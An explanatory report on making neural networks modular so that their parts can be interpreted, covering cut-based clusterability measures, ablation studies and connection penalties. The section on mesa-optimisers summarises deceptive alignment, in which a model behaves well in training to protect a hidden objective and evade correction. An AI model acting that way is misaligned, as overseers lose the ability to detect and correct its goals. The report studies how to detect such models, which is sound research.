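# Training neural networks to be modular, and whether labelled modules would reveal a mesa-optimiser

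## The 2020 proposal and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, so nobody has a plan of the steps the finished network follows, as an engineer has for ordinary software. Most work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, tries to recover a plan after training. Another approach is to train the network to be modular, so that it divides into parts that researchers can study one at a time. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) describes modularity as a design principle under which a system for a complex problem consists of subsystems that solve simpler problems and that engineers can analyse, debug and recombine independently.

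In 2020, Logan Riggs and the forum user Gurkenglas combined this idea with language models in *Using GPT-N to Solve Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They wanted to train a network in a way that encouraged modularity, have a language model describe each module in plain words, and use the descriptions to detect a network pursuing an objective other than the one it was trained on.

### Networks, weights and loss terms

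A neuron in such a network multiplies the output of each neuron in the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes how to turn the network into a weighted graph. Each neuron becomes a point, and each connection between neurons in adjacent layers becomes an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight. The graph omits the biases and the direction in which signals travel, and it treats a strong negative connection the same as an equally strong positive one. Since the method uses only the weights, anyone can draw the graph without running the network.

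Training starts from random weights. A number called the loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times.

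An added loss term changes the number that gradient descent lowers:

total loss = task loss + λ × extra term

The constant λ sets how much the extra term counts relative to the task loss. Suppose a single weight w has task loss (w − 1)², which the task alone would set to 1, and the extra term is w², which penalises size. The total is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ), so the weight ends at about 0.91 with λ = 0.1 and at 0.1 with λ = 9. A weight that the task has no use for goes to zero under any λ above zero. A modularity loss is an extra term that rewards the network for dividing into modules. The simplest imaginable kind would penalise connections between groups of neurons but not those within a group. A connection between groups would then survive only if it reduced the task loss by more than it added to the penalty.

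### Modules and interfaces in software

Programmers faced a version of the same problem in the 1970s. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, define a module as any named set of program statements that other parts of the program can invoke. In one of their examples, a module called GETCOMM gets the next command from a terminal by calling a second module, READT, which reads one line. READT looks up which terminal to read from in TERMADDR, a variable inside GETCOMM.

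The program works until someone adds a third module, GETDATA, which has to read a line of data from a different terminal. GETDATA can use READT only by changing TERMADDR, and after that GETCOMM reads from the wrong terminal. Passing the address to READT as an input fixes this. READT's interface, the route by which other modules affect it, is then an address going in and a line coming out, so a programmer can use READT without knowing anything about GETCOMM.

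Coupling is the degree to which separate modules depend on each other, and the repair lowers it. Shared variables raise it quickly. Stevens and colleagues calculate that when M modules share N variables, a change or an error can spread along N × M × (M − 1) paths, so three modules with 25 variables in common have 150. Cohesion is the degree to which the contents of one module belong together. Stevens and colleagues rank it on a six-step scale from coincidental, where the statements have no meaningful relationship, to functional, where every statement serves a single function such as computing a square root. They also give a test that anticipates the 2020 proposal rather closely, which is to write one sentence saying what the module does. If the sentence needs a comma or a second verb, the module probably has more than one function.

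*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists the expected benefits of modular programming. The one that matters for interpretability is that a person can study the system one module at a time. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step was a module, and every module relied on the exact format in which the program stored its text, so changing that format meant changing them all. In the second, one module hid the storage format from the rest, so only that module had to change. Parnas thought a reader could understand the first version only as a whole, though he called this a subjective judgement.

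He added that the two versions might be identical once assembled into running code. The divisions were in the source text that people worked from. A trained network has no source text, so any modules it has must show up in its weights or in what it does. Stevens and colleagues found existing programs hard to split without adding complexity, and intended their techniques for designing modules from the start. The 2020 proposal likewise imposes modularity during training.

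### Carrying the idea over to neurons

Riggs and Gurkenglas use the same definition of modularity as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. A network is modular to the extent that its neurons divide into sets, called modules, with strong connections within each set and weak ones between sets. Strong weights within a module stand in for cohesion, weak weights between modules stand in for low coupling, and the connections between modules form the interface.

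Describing a network as a graph leaves out part of the software idea of modularity. Cohesion in a program concerns purpose, while a graph's weights show only which neurons are connected. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) separates a structural side of modularity from a functional one. The structural side, called structural modularity here, is the division of neurons into groups, which researchers can easily measure from a graph. The functional side, called functional specialisation here, is the requirement that the groups do independent jobs, which is much harder to measure.

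Researchers usually test for functional specialisation by ablation, which means switching off part of a network, commonly by setting its outputs to zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do. The strictest version, double dissociation, comes from neuroscience and requires that removing one part harms task A but spares task B, and that removing another part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) require it in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

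A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) describes circuits as parts that can be understood as performing a specific task. Because circuits are identified by behaviour and modules by connections, one circuit may run through several modules.

The 2020 proposal concerns modules made of neurons, but in superposition a network represents more features than it has neurons, so single neurons help represent several features at once. A related difficulty arises when a network keeps two computations separate but spreads both across all its neurons. Saha and colleagues show this in small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Ablating groups of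 neurons separated the tasks with a score of 0.59 in networks with one type of nonlinear function and 0.00 in networks with another. In the second kind of network, the score rose to 0.47 when Saha and colleagues first learned a linear change of coordinates and then ablated directions in the network's activity, each a fixed mixture of many neurons.

### Mesa-optimisers and inner misalignment

The failures that Riggs and Gurkenglas hoped to catch are described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser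 because it runs no search. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser, and its mesa-objective is the objective its search uses. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to the whole network, because of the algorithm it runs, and not to a smaller agent inside it.

Programmers choose the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective gradient descent happened to find that did well in training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two.

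An agent might learn to walk through mazes in which every door is red, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these training mazes, it would take the same steps and collect the same rewards whether its mesa-objective was "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first objective would walk to the door, while an agent with the second would walk just as competently to a red object.

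No amount of watching these agents in the training mazes would tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues express the reason in a formula. Let θ be the weights, π(θ) the policy that the network with those weights follows, B the training objective and M the mesa-objective. Assume that the network follows the best policy by its own lights. Training then looks for

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[M(π | θ)]

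and M enters the first expression only through the policy it produces. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data receive the same score, and training has no ground for preferring either.

Richer data do not always help. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the data show that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can. Training selects on behaviour, so it does not distinguish between them.

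Deceptive alignment is a harder case, in which a misaligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves its own objective later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid that runs for five episodes. The training objective rewards reaching corner A, the mesa-objective counts the episodes in which the agent reaches corner B, and training can modify the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives and it reaches B in the three remaining episodes, so the second plan scores higher on its mesa-objective.

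The example assumes the conditions they consider necessary: an objective that extends beyond a single weight update, some model of the training objective inside the network, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Under these conditions, an aligned model and a deceptive one would both behave well in training, so good behaviour there can't distinguish them.

Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative and left open whether mesa-optimisers would arise. They said one thing that would help was a method for determining whether a system is performing optimisation and what it is optimising for. Such a method would require examining the network's internals.

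### The proposal and its assumptions

Riggs and Gurkenglas proposed starting with a loss term that would enforce the kind of modularity found in well-designed software. They suggested computing it with a Gomory-Hu tree, a compact record of how much connection one would have to cut to separate any two neurons. They would then apply the term to a GPT, one of OpenAI's family of language models. They were unsure whether it would be better to train a model from scratch with the modified loss or to train the existing GPT-2 further with the term added, in the hope that GPT-2 would keep its capabilities.

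The proposal then uses a second language model, an ordinary GPT with no special training for modularity. *Using GPT-N to Solve Interpretability of Neural Networks* calls this model GPT-N, where N stands for whichever version proves strong enough. GPT-N takes in the first model's modules one by one and describes each in natural language. These descriptions, called module labels, should help people understand what the first model is doing. Riggs and Gurkenglas also expect the labels to reveal inner misalignment, but they give no procedure for this.

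Hubinger and colleagues had discussed selecting networks by their internal workings as well as their behaviour, and had pointed out that ordinary penalties on the size of weights already do this coarsely. A modularity loss is a more elaborate way of doing the same. It is meant to make the network readable and does not penalise a bad objective, so whoever reads the labels has to detect one.

The plan needs all of the following claims to hold, and experiments can check each one.

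1. A loss for modularity exists. Someone can compute it from a network, gradient descent can lower it, and lowering it produces groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Researchers can check this by training networks with and without the term and comparing how well they divide.

2. Capability survives the loss term. Riggs and Gurkenglas expected to lose some, and asked whether the task part of the loss would reveal how much or whether they would need language tests such as the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

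3. People can read small networks, given enough time. If a modular network is a collection of small networks with sparse connections between them, then someone who can read the parts and the interfaces can read the whole. The evidence on offer was a set of very small networks in an interactive demonstration, NN Playground. The claim contains a further one, that neurons which belong together by their weights also do a job that fits in a sentence, and ablation can test that separately.

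4. A language model can read whatever a human can. Riggs and Gurkenglas argued that GPT-3 could already turn comments into code and that the reverse should not be fundamentally harder, which readers of the post disputed straight away. Here the check is to compare labels with the functions of modules that researchers already understand.

5. The labels expose bad objectives. Given the labels for the two maze agents and nothing else, a reader should be able to pick out the one that heads for red things before either agent has met a blue door.

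## How to measure whether a network is modular

A modularity loss must be low for networks that divide into modules and high for networks that do not. Riggs and Gurkenglas wanted to derive theirs from the minimum cuts of the network's graph, but this works only on small examples.

### Minimum cuts and the Gomory-Hu tree

A cut between two neurons, s and t, divides all the neurons in the graph into two sets, one containing s and the other containing t. Its size is the total weight of the edges between the sets. The minimum cut is the smallest such cut, so its size is the least total edge weight one would have to remove to leave no path from s to t.

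A graph with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, and each pair has a minimum cut. A Gomory-Hu tree stores a minimum cut for every pair using n − 1 edges. The tree contains the same neurons as the graph, but its edges need not match real connections. The lightest edge on the tree path between two neurons gives the weight of their minimum cut, and deleting that edge splits the neurons into the two sides of a minimum cut.

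Suppose six neurons form two triangles, a-b-c and d-e-f, with weight 3 on every edge, and an edge of weight 1 joins c to d. Separating a from b requires removing edges with a total weight of at least 6, such as both of a's edges. Separating a from d requires removing only the edge of weight 1. One Gomory-Hu tree for this graph has the edges a–c, b–c, c–d, d–e and d–f, with weights 6, 6, 1, 6 and 6. The tree's weak edge marks the boundary between the triangles, so a loss that rewarded a few weak edges among strong ones would seem to reward modules.

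Larger groups behave differently. The following calculation is original to this report, but a reader can check it by hand. It uses two groups of 100 neurons, with a connection of weight 1 between every pair of neurons in the same group. Each neuron also has weak links to the other group, with a total weight of 5 spread evenly over that group's 100 neurons. By any ordinary standard these groups are modules, since about 95% of each neuron's connection weight stays inside its own group.

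Separating the two groups cuts 100 × 5 = 500 connections, while isolating a single neuron cuts only 99 + 5 = 104. The smallest cut that separates any two neurons, even two in different groups, therefore isolates one of them. The tree can be a star, with one neuron in the middle and 199 edges of weight 104, and such a tree does not show that the graph has two groups.

This problem is general, because a minimum cut between two neurons can never exceed the total connection of either one, while the connection between two groups grows with the number of neurons in them. In this example, the tree would show the boundary only if the links between groups came to less than 1 per neuron, or about 1% of each neuron's total connection. A loss built on the tree would therefore miss modules unless they were almost completely separate.

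### The normalised cut

The obvious repair is to compare the weight that leaves a group with the size of the group. The normalised cut, or n-cut, does this. For a division of the neurons into sets X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the weight running from the set to all other neurons, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the total connections of the neurons in it. In the example, each group has a volume of 100 × 104 = 10,400, so the n-cut for the two groups is 500/10,400 twice over, or about 0.10. Splitting off one neuron gives 104/104 for that neuron and 104/20,696 for the other 199, or about 1.0 in all. The n-cut thus prefers the groups by a factor of ten, where the minimum cut preferred the single neuron.

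Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k sets at random, then pick one of its neurons' connections, favouring stronger ones, the probability that the connection leads out of the set is the n-cut divided by k. With 12 sets, an n-cut of 6 means that, on average, half of a set's connection strength leads out of it. If the neurons were divided into 12 equal sets without regard to their connections, about 11/12 would lead out, giving an n-cut near 11.

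### Spectral clustering and Newman's modularity

The n-cut scores a given division of a graph. Finding the division with the lowest score is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as graphs grow. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem.

The normalised Laplacian is a matrix computed from the network's weights. It acts on a list of numbers, one per neuron, and subtracts from each neuron's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have nearly equal numbers in the eigenvector.

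In the example with 200 neurons, each neuron in one group gets the number +1 and each neuron in the other gets −1. The neighbours of a +1 neuron average (99 − 5)/104, or about 0.904, so the matrix turns its +1 into 0.096. These numbers form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.096, which is also the n-cut of the two groups. Apart from the trivial solution, in which all neurons have the same number, this is the smallest eigenvalue. The next is about 1.01, and the wide gap reflects the clear division. Spectral clustering takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, treats each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and groups nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering routine. In this example, the two groups land on two separate points.

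The user has to choose k. Newman's modularity, usually written Q, avoids this by comparing the weight inside groups with what chance would put there:

Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of neuron i's connections, W is the total weight in the graph, and δ is 1 if the two neurons share a group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2W is the weight expected between them if connections were random but each neuron kept its total weight. Connections within the two groups of 100 carry 95% of the weight, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q is about 0.45. Splitting off one neuron leaves 99% of the weight inside groups, but that is also the share expected by chance, so Q is about zero. Putting every neuron in one group also gives a Q of zero.

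*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies Q to a graph of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The graph links heads that communicate. Its largest connected part contains 133 of the 144 heads, and the search divided them into five groups with Q = 0.283. The search is partly random, so the paper repeats it with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five groups and one gave six, and Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. All five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, were grouped together in every run.

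That stability is encouraging, but a Q of 0.283 is hard to interpret on its own. Because the algorithm searches for the best division it can find, even a random graph usually scores above zero. The n-cut has the same problem, so any claim that a network is modular needs a baseline.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues used two baselines. The first is the same architecture with its random starting weights, which shows whether training made the network more clusterable. The second is a set of 50 copies of the trained network, each with the weights shuffled within every layer. Shuffling keeps the number of zeros and the mix of strong and weak connections but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the arrangement must be responsible.

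Most of their networks classified small pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Before training, their n-cuts for 12 clusters were 10.2 to 10.4. Some training runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or pruning, which removed weak connections until 90% of the weights were zero. An L1 penalty adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss.

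| Network and task | Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | dropout, pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
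| VGG-16 (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | standard | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks are consistently more clusterable than their shuffles, but not by much. Dividing the third row by 12 shows that, on average, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight leaves the cluster in the trained network, against 77% in the shuffles. Nobody could study clusters this interconnected in isolation. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, an earlier version of the work, calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles.

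The strange values in the table point to a weakness of the n-cut. A few neurons with no connections to the rest of the network add zero to the sum, so a network can get a low n-cut just by having small disconnected groups. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near zero for this reason when they penalised squared weights (an L2 penalty), and they retrained those networks. Something similar may explain why shuffling the L1 networks lowered the n-cut to 2.72.

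Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights. But the difference was small for ResNet-50, which scored 4.125 against 4.185 for its shuffled copies, and for Inception-V3, which scored 2.906 against 2.938. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six almost entirely because of its architecture, since shuffling its weights barely changes the score.

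The result can also depend on the number of clusters. Pruned networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters. With only two clusters, none of the 40 networks that Filan and colleagues tested was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

### Where the clusters come from

To test whether gradient descent alone makes networks clusterable, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed at their starting value of about 10.3. After pruning, they fell to 9.34, the same as the shuffles. Ten networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 noise images memorised every label, and each had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles (8.75 on average, against 9.15).

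So networks become more clusterable as they learn. But networks that memorised random labels were about as clusterable as those that learned to recognise digits, even though random labels have no sub-tasks for a module to perform, or at least none that a person could name. This is evidence against assuming that a cluster in the weights has a meaningful function.

Other experiments used tasks that do have natural parts. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A separate group of neurons could process each half. In the control task, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to name it. Pruned networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, by 0.72 on the addition task and 0.11 on the control. With clothing images, whose classes are also numbered, the margins were 0.41 and 0.35, but the addition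 networks had a higher n-cut than the control networks (8.64 against 8.45).

Filan and colleagues also mixed MNIST with images whose vertical lines the network had to count. If separate regions of a network handled separate kinds of input, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either task alone. The mixture's n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. They caution that the line images were artificial, so the result may not generalise.

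### Whether clusters have separate functions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters' functions more directly. They reasoned that in an ideal modular network, each sub-task is necessary, only one cluster of neurons performs it, and that cluster does nothing else. Removing a cluster should then hurt performance (importance), and the neurons in a cluster should respond to the same features of the input (coherence).

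One study clustered the neurons in image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity. It compared each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The random groups are essential because removing many neurons usually does some damage, whichever ones they are.

Hod and colleagues found that clusters were important more often than chance would predict, even when they were identified from weights alone. On average, though, the clusters were not always more important than random groups. A few mattered a great deal, but many did not. The clusters were also reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class label, so there was not, for example, one module for cats and another for lorries. Neither measure establishes double dissociation, since a group can be important because several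 tasks share it.

Later papers summarise the 2021 experiments in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* differently. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that sparse connections between two modules led them to specialise. *Clustering units in neural networks* cites the same work as finding that even extremely sparse connections do not always guarantee separate functions. Both can be true if sparsity encourages specialisation without ensuring it, but a modularity loss would need sparsity to ensure it.

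*Clustering units in neural networks* leaves connections aside and clusters neurons by the similarity of their functions, which requires deciding what similarity means. Upstream measures look at how neurons respond to inputs. One is the covariance of two neurons' activity across the data set, and another compares which small changes to the input affect them. Downstream measures look at what the neurons do to the output. The most interesting of these uses second derivatives of the loss L:

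Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

where hᵢ is the activity of neuron i and the sum runs over K inputs. The derivative is zero if the effect of changing neuron i does not depend on neuron j, so a high value means that the two neurons interact in producing the loss. The study then searched for the division of each hidden layer that gave the highest Q, treating similarity as if it were connection weight.

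Two upstream measures usually agreed on which neurons belonged together, as did two downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. For example, two neurons might both respond to a closed loop in a digit, while one raises the score for 8 and the other lowers the score for 1. A description of what activates a module may therefore apply to a different set of neurons than a description of what the module does to the output. Dropout raised modularity scores greatly, while other common penalties had modest effects, so a network's score also depends on training choices unrelated to its task.

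### Modules that are not sets of neurons

All of these measures assign whole neurons to groups. In October 2026 Saha and colleagues argued that this can miss real modules. For example, a network might store two unrelated quantities, x and y, in two neurons, one holding x + y and the other x − y. Removing either neuron damages both quantities, so the network looks entangled. But adding the neurons' outputs gives 2x, and subtracting them gives 2y. The quantities are separate, but they lie along directions rotated relative to the neurons.

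Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q (unrelated to Newman's Q) that turns a layer's activity into three blocks of coordinates, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last. A permutation only reorders neurons, so it succeeds only if separate sets of neurons do the two tasks. An orthogonal matrix can rotate the activity, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew it, within a limit.

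To test a division, they set one block to zero at every time step, convert the rest back into neuron activity and let the network continue. Their double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

where Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own block is missing, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the drop when the other task's block is missing. If removing block A costs task A 60 points and task B 10, and removing block B costs task B 50 points and task A 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The formula uses the smaller intended effect and the larger side effect, so one clean ablation cannot make up for a messy one.

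In the recurrent networks where ablating neurons gave an index of 0.00, rotation alone raised it to 0.37. Another set of networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. Neither reordering nor rotation separated the two decisions. With a general linear map, removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, while removing the colour block mainly reduced accuracy on colour.

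A sufficiently flexible map might create such a separation where none exists, but Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion and colour networks that make it hard to dismiss the result as an artefact of the method. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share a computation also stayed inseparable. For two versions of the same comparison, one with a memory delay, the highest index under any setting was 0.05.

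A part of a network can carry information that the network does not depend on, so the popular shortcut of checking what information a part carries can mislead. In the same networks, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. In Swin-Base, an image model, Saha and colleagues separated the content of a picture from its artistic style. Images close together in the style block shared a style 16 times as often as images close together in the content block. Dividing the neurons into sets instead gave a ratio of only 1.1. This test, like their work on syntax and meaning in language models, measures where information lies and involves no ablation. They name behavioural tests as the next step. The method also needs examples of both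 functions in advance, which limits its use for finding a function nobody suspects.

Some behaviours do depend on small sets of whole neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B for such sets without specifying behaviours beforehand. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The behaviours included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. Behaviour on the other 89.7% might rely on larger groups, on directions that don't line up with individual neurons, or on nothing separable.

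### Decompositionality

Another approach defines modularity by what a network's parts can do without the rest. Lee, Seong and colleagues do this for classifiers in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026). For each class, they copy the network and learn which neurons or channels to delete, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Each resulting component scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

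The network counts as decomposable if it meets three conditions. The combined components must disagree with the original network on at most 10% of difficult inputs, which are the 20% of inputs where the original's top two classes were closest. Any two components must share at most 50% of the units they use between them. Each component must drop at least 30% of the original's units.

Testing only difficult inputs makes the first condition harder to meet, because a damaged classifier can still do well on easy ones. The overlap condition rules out using what is in effect the same subnetwork for every class, which Lee and colleagues observed in practice. Wanda, an existing pruning method, produced components that classified only 1% of difficult inputs differently from the original, but their overlap was 99%.

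BERT-small, a small language model, met all the conditions when it sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. The disagreement was 5.2%, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error, and the largest overlap was 36%. It failed when it sorted news articles into four topics, where the disagreement was 21%. ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a transformer for images, both failed on CIFAR-10. Their components preserved the original network's decisions only when they overlapped almost completely.

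The overlap condition is less strict than it appears. Each BERT component kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and together use three quarters, so their expected overlap is 33%. The largest overlap between components was 36%, which rules out near-copies, but the components are no more separate than random selection would make them. The definition also doesn't limit the connections between neurons in different components, so a network can be decomposable in this sense and still have a high n-cut.

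Lee and colleagues conclude that architecture determines decompositionality, because language transformers passed their test and vision models failed it. Their results don't fit this conclusion well. The language transformers failed the test on one of the two language tasks, and DeiT-small, one of the vision models, is also a transformer, so the task and the type of data may matter as much as the architecture. They acknowledge that the two language tasks differ in subject, vocabulary and number of classes, and that finding the cause of the different results would take a controlled study.

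## Penalties on connections between neurons

A connection between two biological neurons takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal, and all three effects increase with its length. Neuroscientists have long suspected that brains are modular partly because evolution favoured fewer and shorter connections. A penalty on connections similarly discourages them in an artificial network, and the first good evidence that this produces modules came from simulated evolution.

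### Modules from simulated evolution

Simulated evolution copies networks with random mutations, copying the best performers more often. It usually produces tangled networks, even for tasks with obvious parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved modular ones by repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. One of their systems evolved circuits of NAND gates, which are basic logic elements. *Facilitated Variation*, a later paper on the same system, confirms that circuits evolved towards a single fixed goal are non-modular, even though the goal can be split into two XOR operations and an OR.

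Kashtan and Alon suggest that switching goals pushes the population towards a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together. If a separate part of the network handles each subgoal, a new goal requires changing only how the parts combine.

This is hard to turn into a training method. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change, that it can fail with other types of network, and that nobody has a clear method for designing such goals for neural networks. For a language model, someone would have to know, before training began, the shared sub-tasks of predicting text.

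Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained a target pattern. Each network had at most 23 neurons, including the inputs. In half of the experiments, selection depended only on the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. In the other half, it also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only 25% of the time.

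After 25,000 generations, the median Newman's Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When Clune and colleagues split each network into the two groups that maximised Q, the left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, the network contained one neuron whose output always matched the correct answer to the left-hand question and another whose output did the same for the right-hand question. No network evolved without the cost had such a pair.

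The penalty did not hurt performance. The median network with the penalty made no mistakes, while the median network without it got 98% right. The modular networks also adapted faster when the question changed from "both halves" to "either half", taking a median of 3 generations instead of 65.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favour the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well, but making mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one did not work as well.

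In one control, however, the task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all of them. The connection cost still raised Q, though by less. A penalty can therefore produce modules even when the task has no separate parts, and such a module might have no sensible function for a label to describe.

### Making clusterability differentiable

Evolution can use any score, but gradient descent needs one that changes smoothly with the weights. A network's n-cut does not change smoothly, because computing it involves sorting neurons into groups, and a neuron is either in a group or not.

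Filan and colleagues got round this by penalising eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Mathematical results known as Cheeger inequalities connect the k-th smallest eigenvalue to how easily a graph divides into k groups, with a lower eigenvalue meaning an easier division. Eigenvalues also have derivatives, as long as no two of them coincide. The normalised Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix

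L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix, A contains the absolute values of the weights, and D contains each neuron's total connection strength. If u is the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to the eigenvalue λₖ, the effect of changing a weight w is

∂λₖ/∂w = Σᵢⱼ uᵢ uⱼ ∂Lᵢⱼ/∂w

In the earlier example with two groups of 100 neurons, strengthening a connection between the groups raises the second eigenvalue about 20 times as fast as strengthening a connection inside a group lowers it. Gradient descent on the eigenvalue would therefore mostly weaken the connections between groups, as intended.

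Training could also change a network's eigenvalues without changing what the network computes, by doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it. Filan and colleagues therefore rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a standard overall size and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

They tested the penalty on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The penalty applied to the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row below gives the average over ten networks, and the n-cut is for 12 clusters.

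| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

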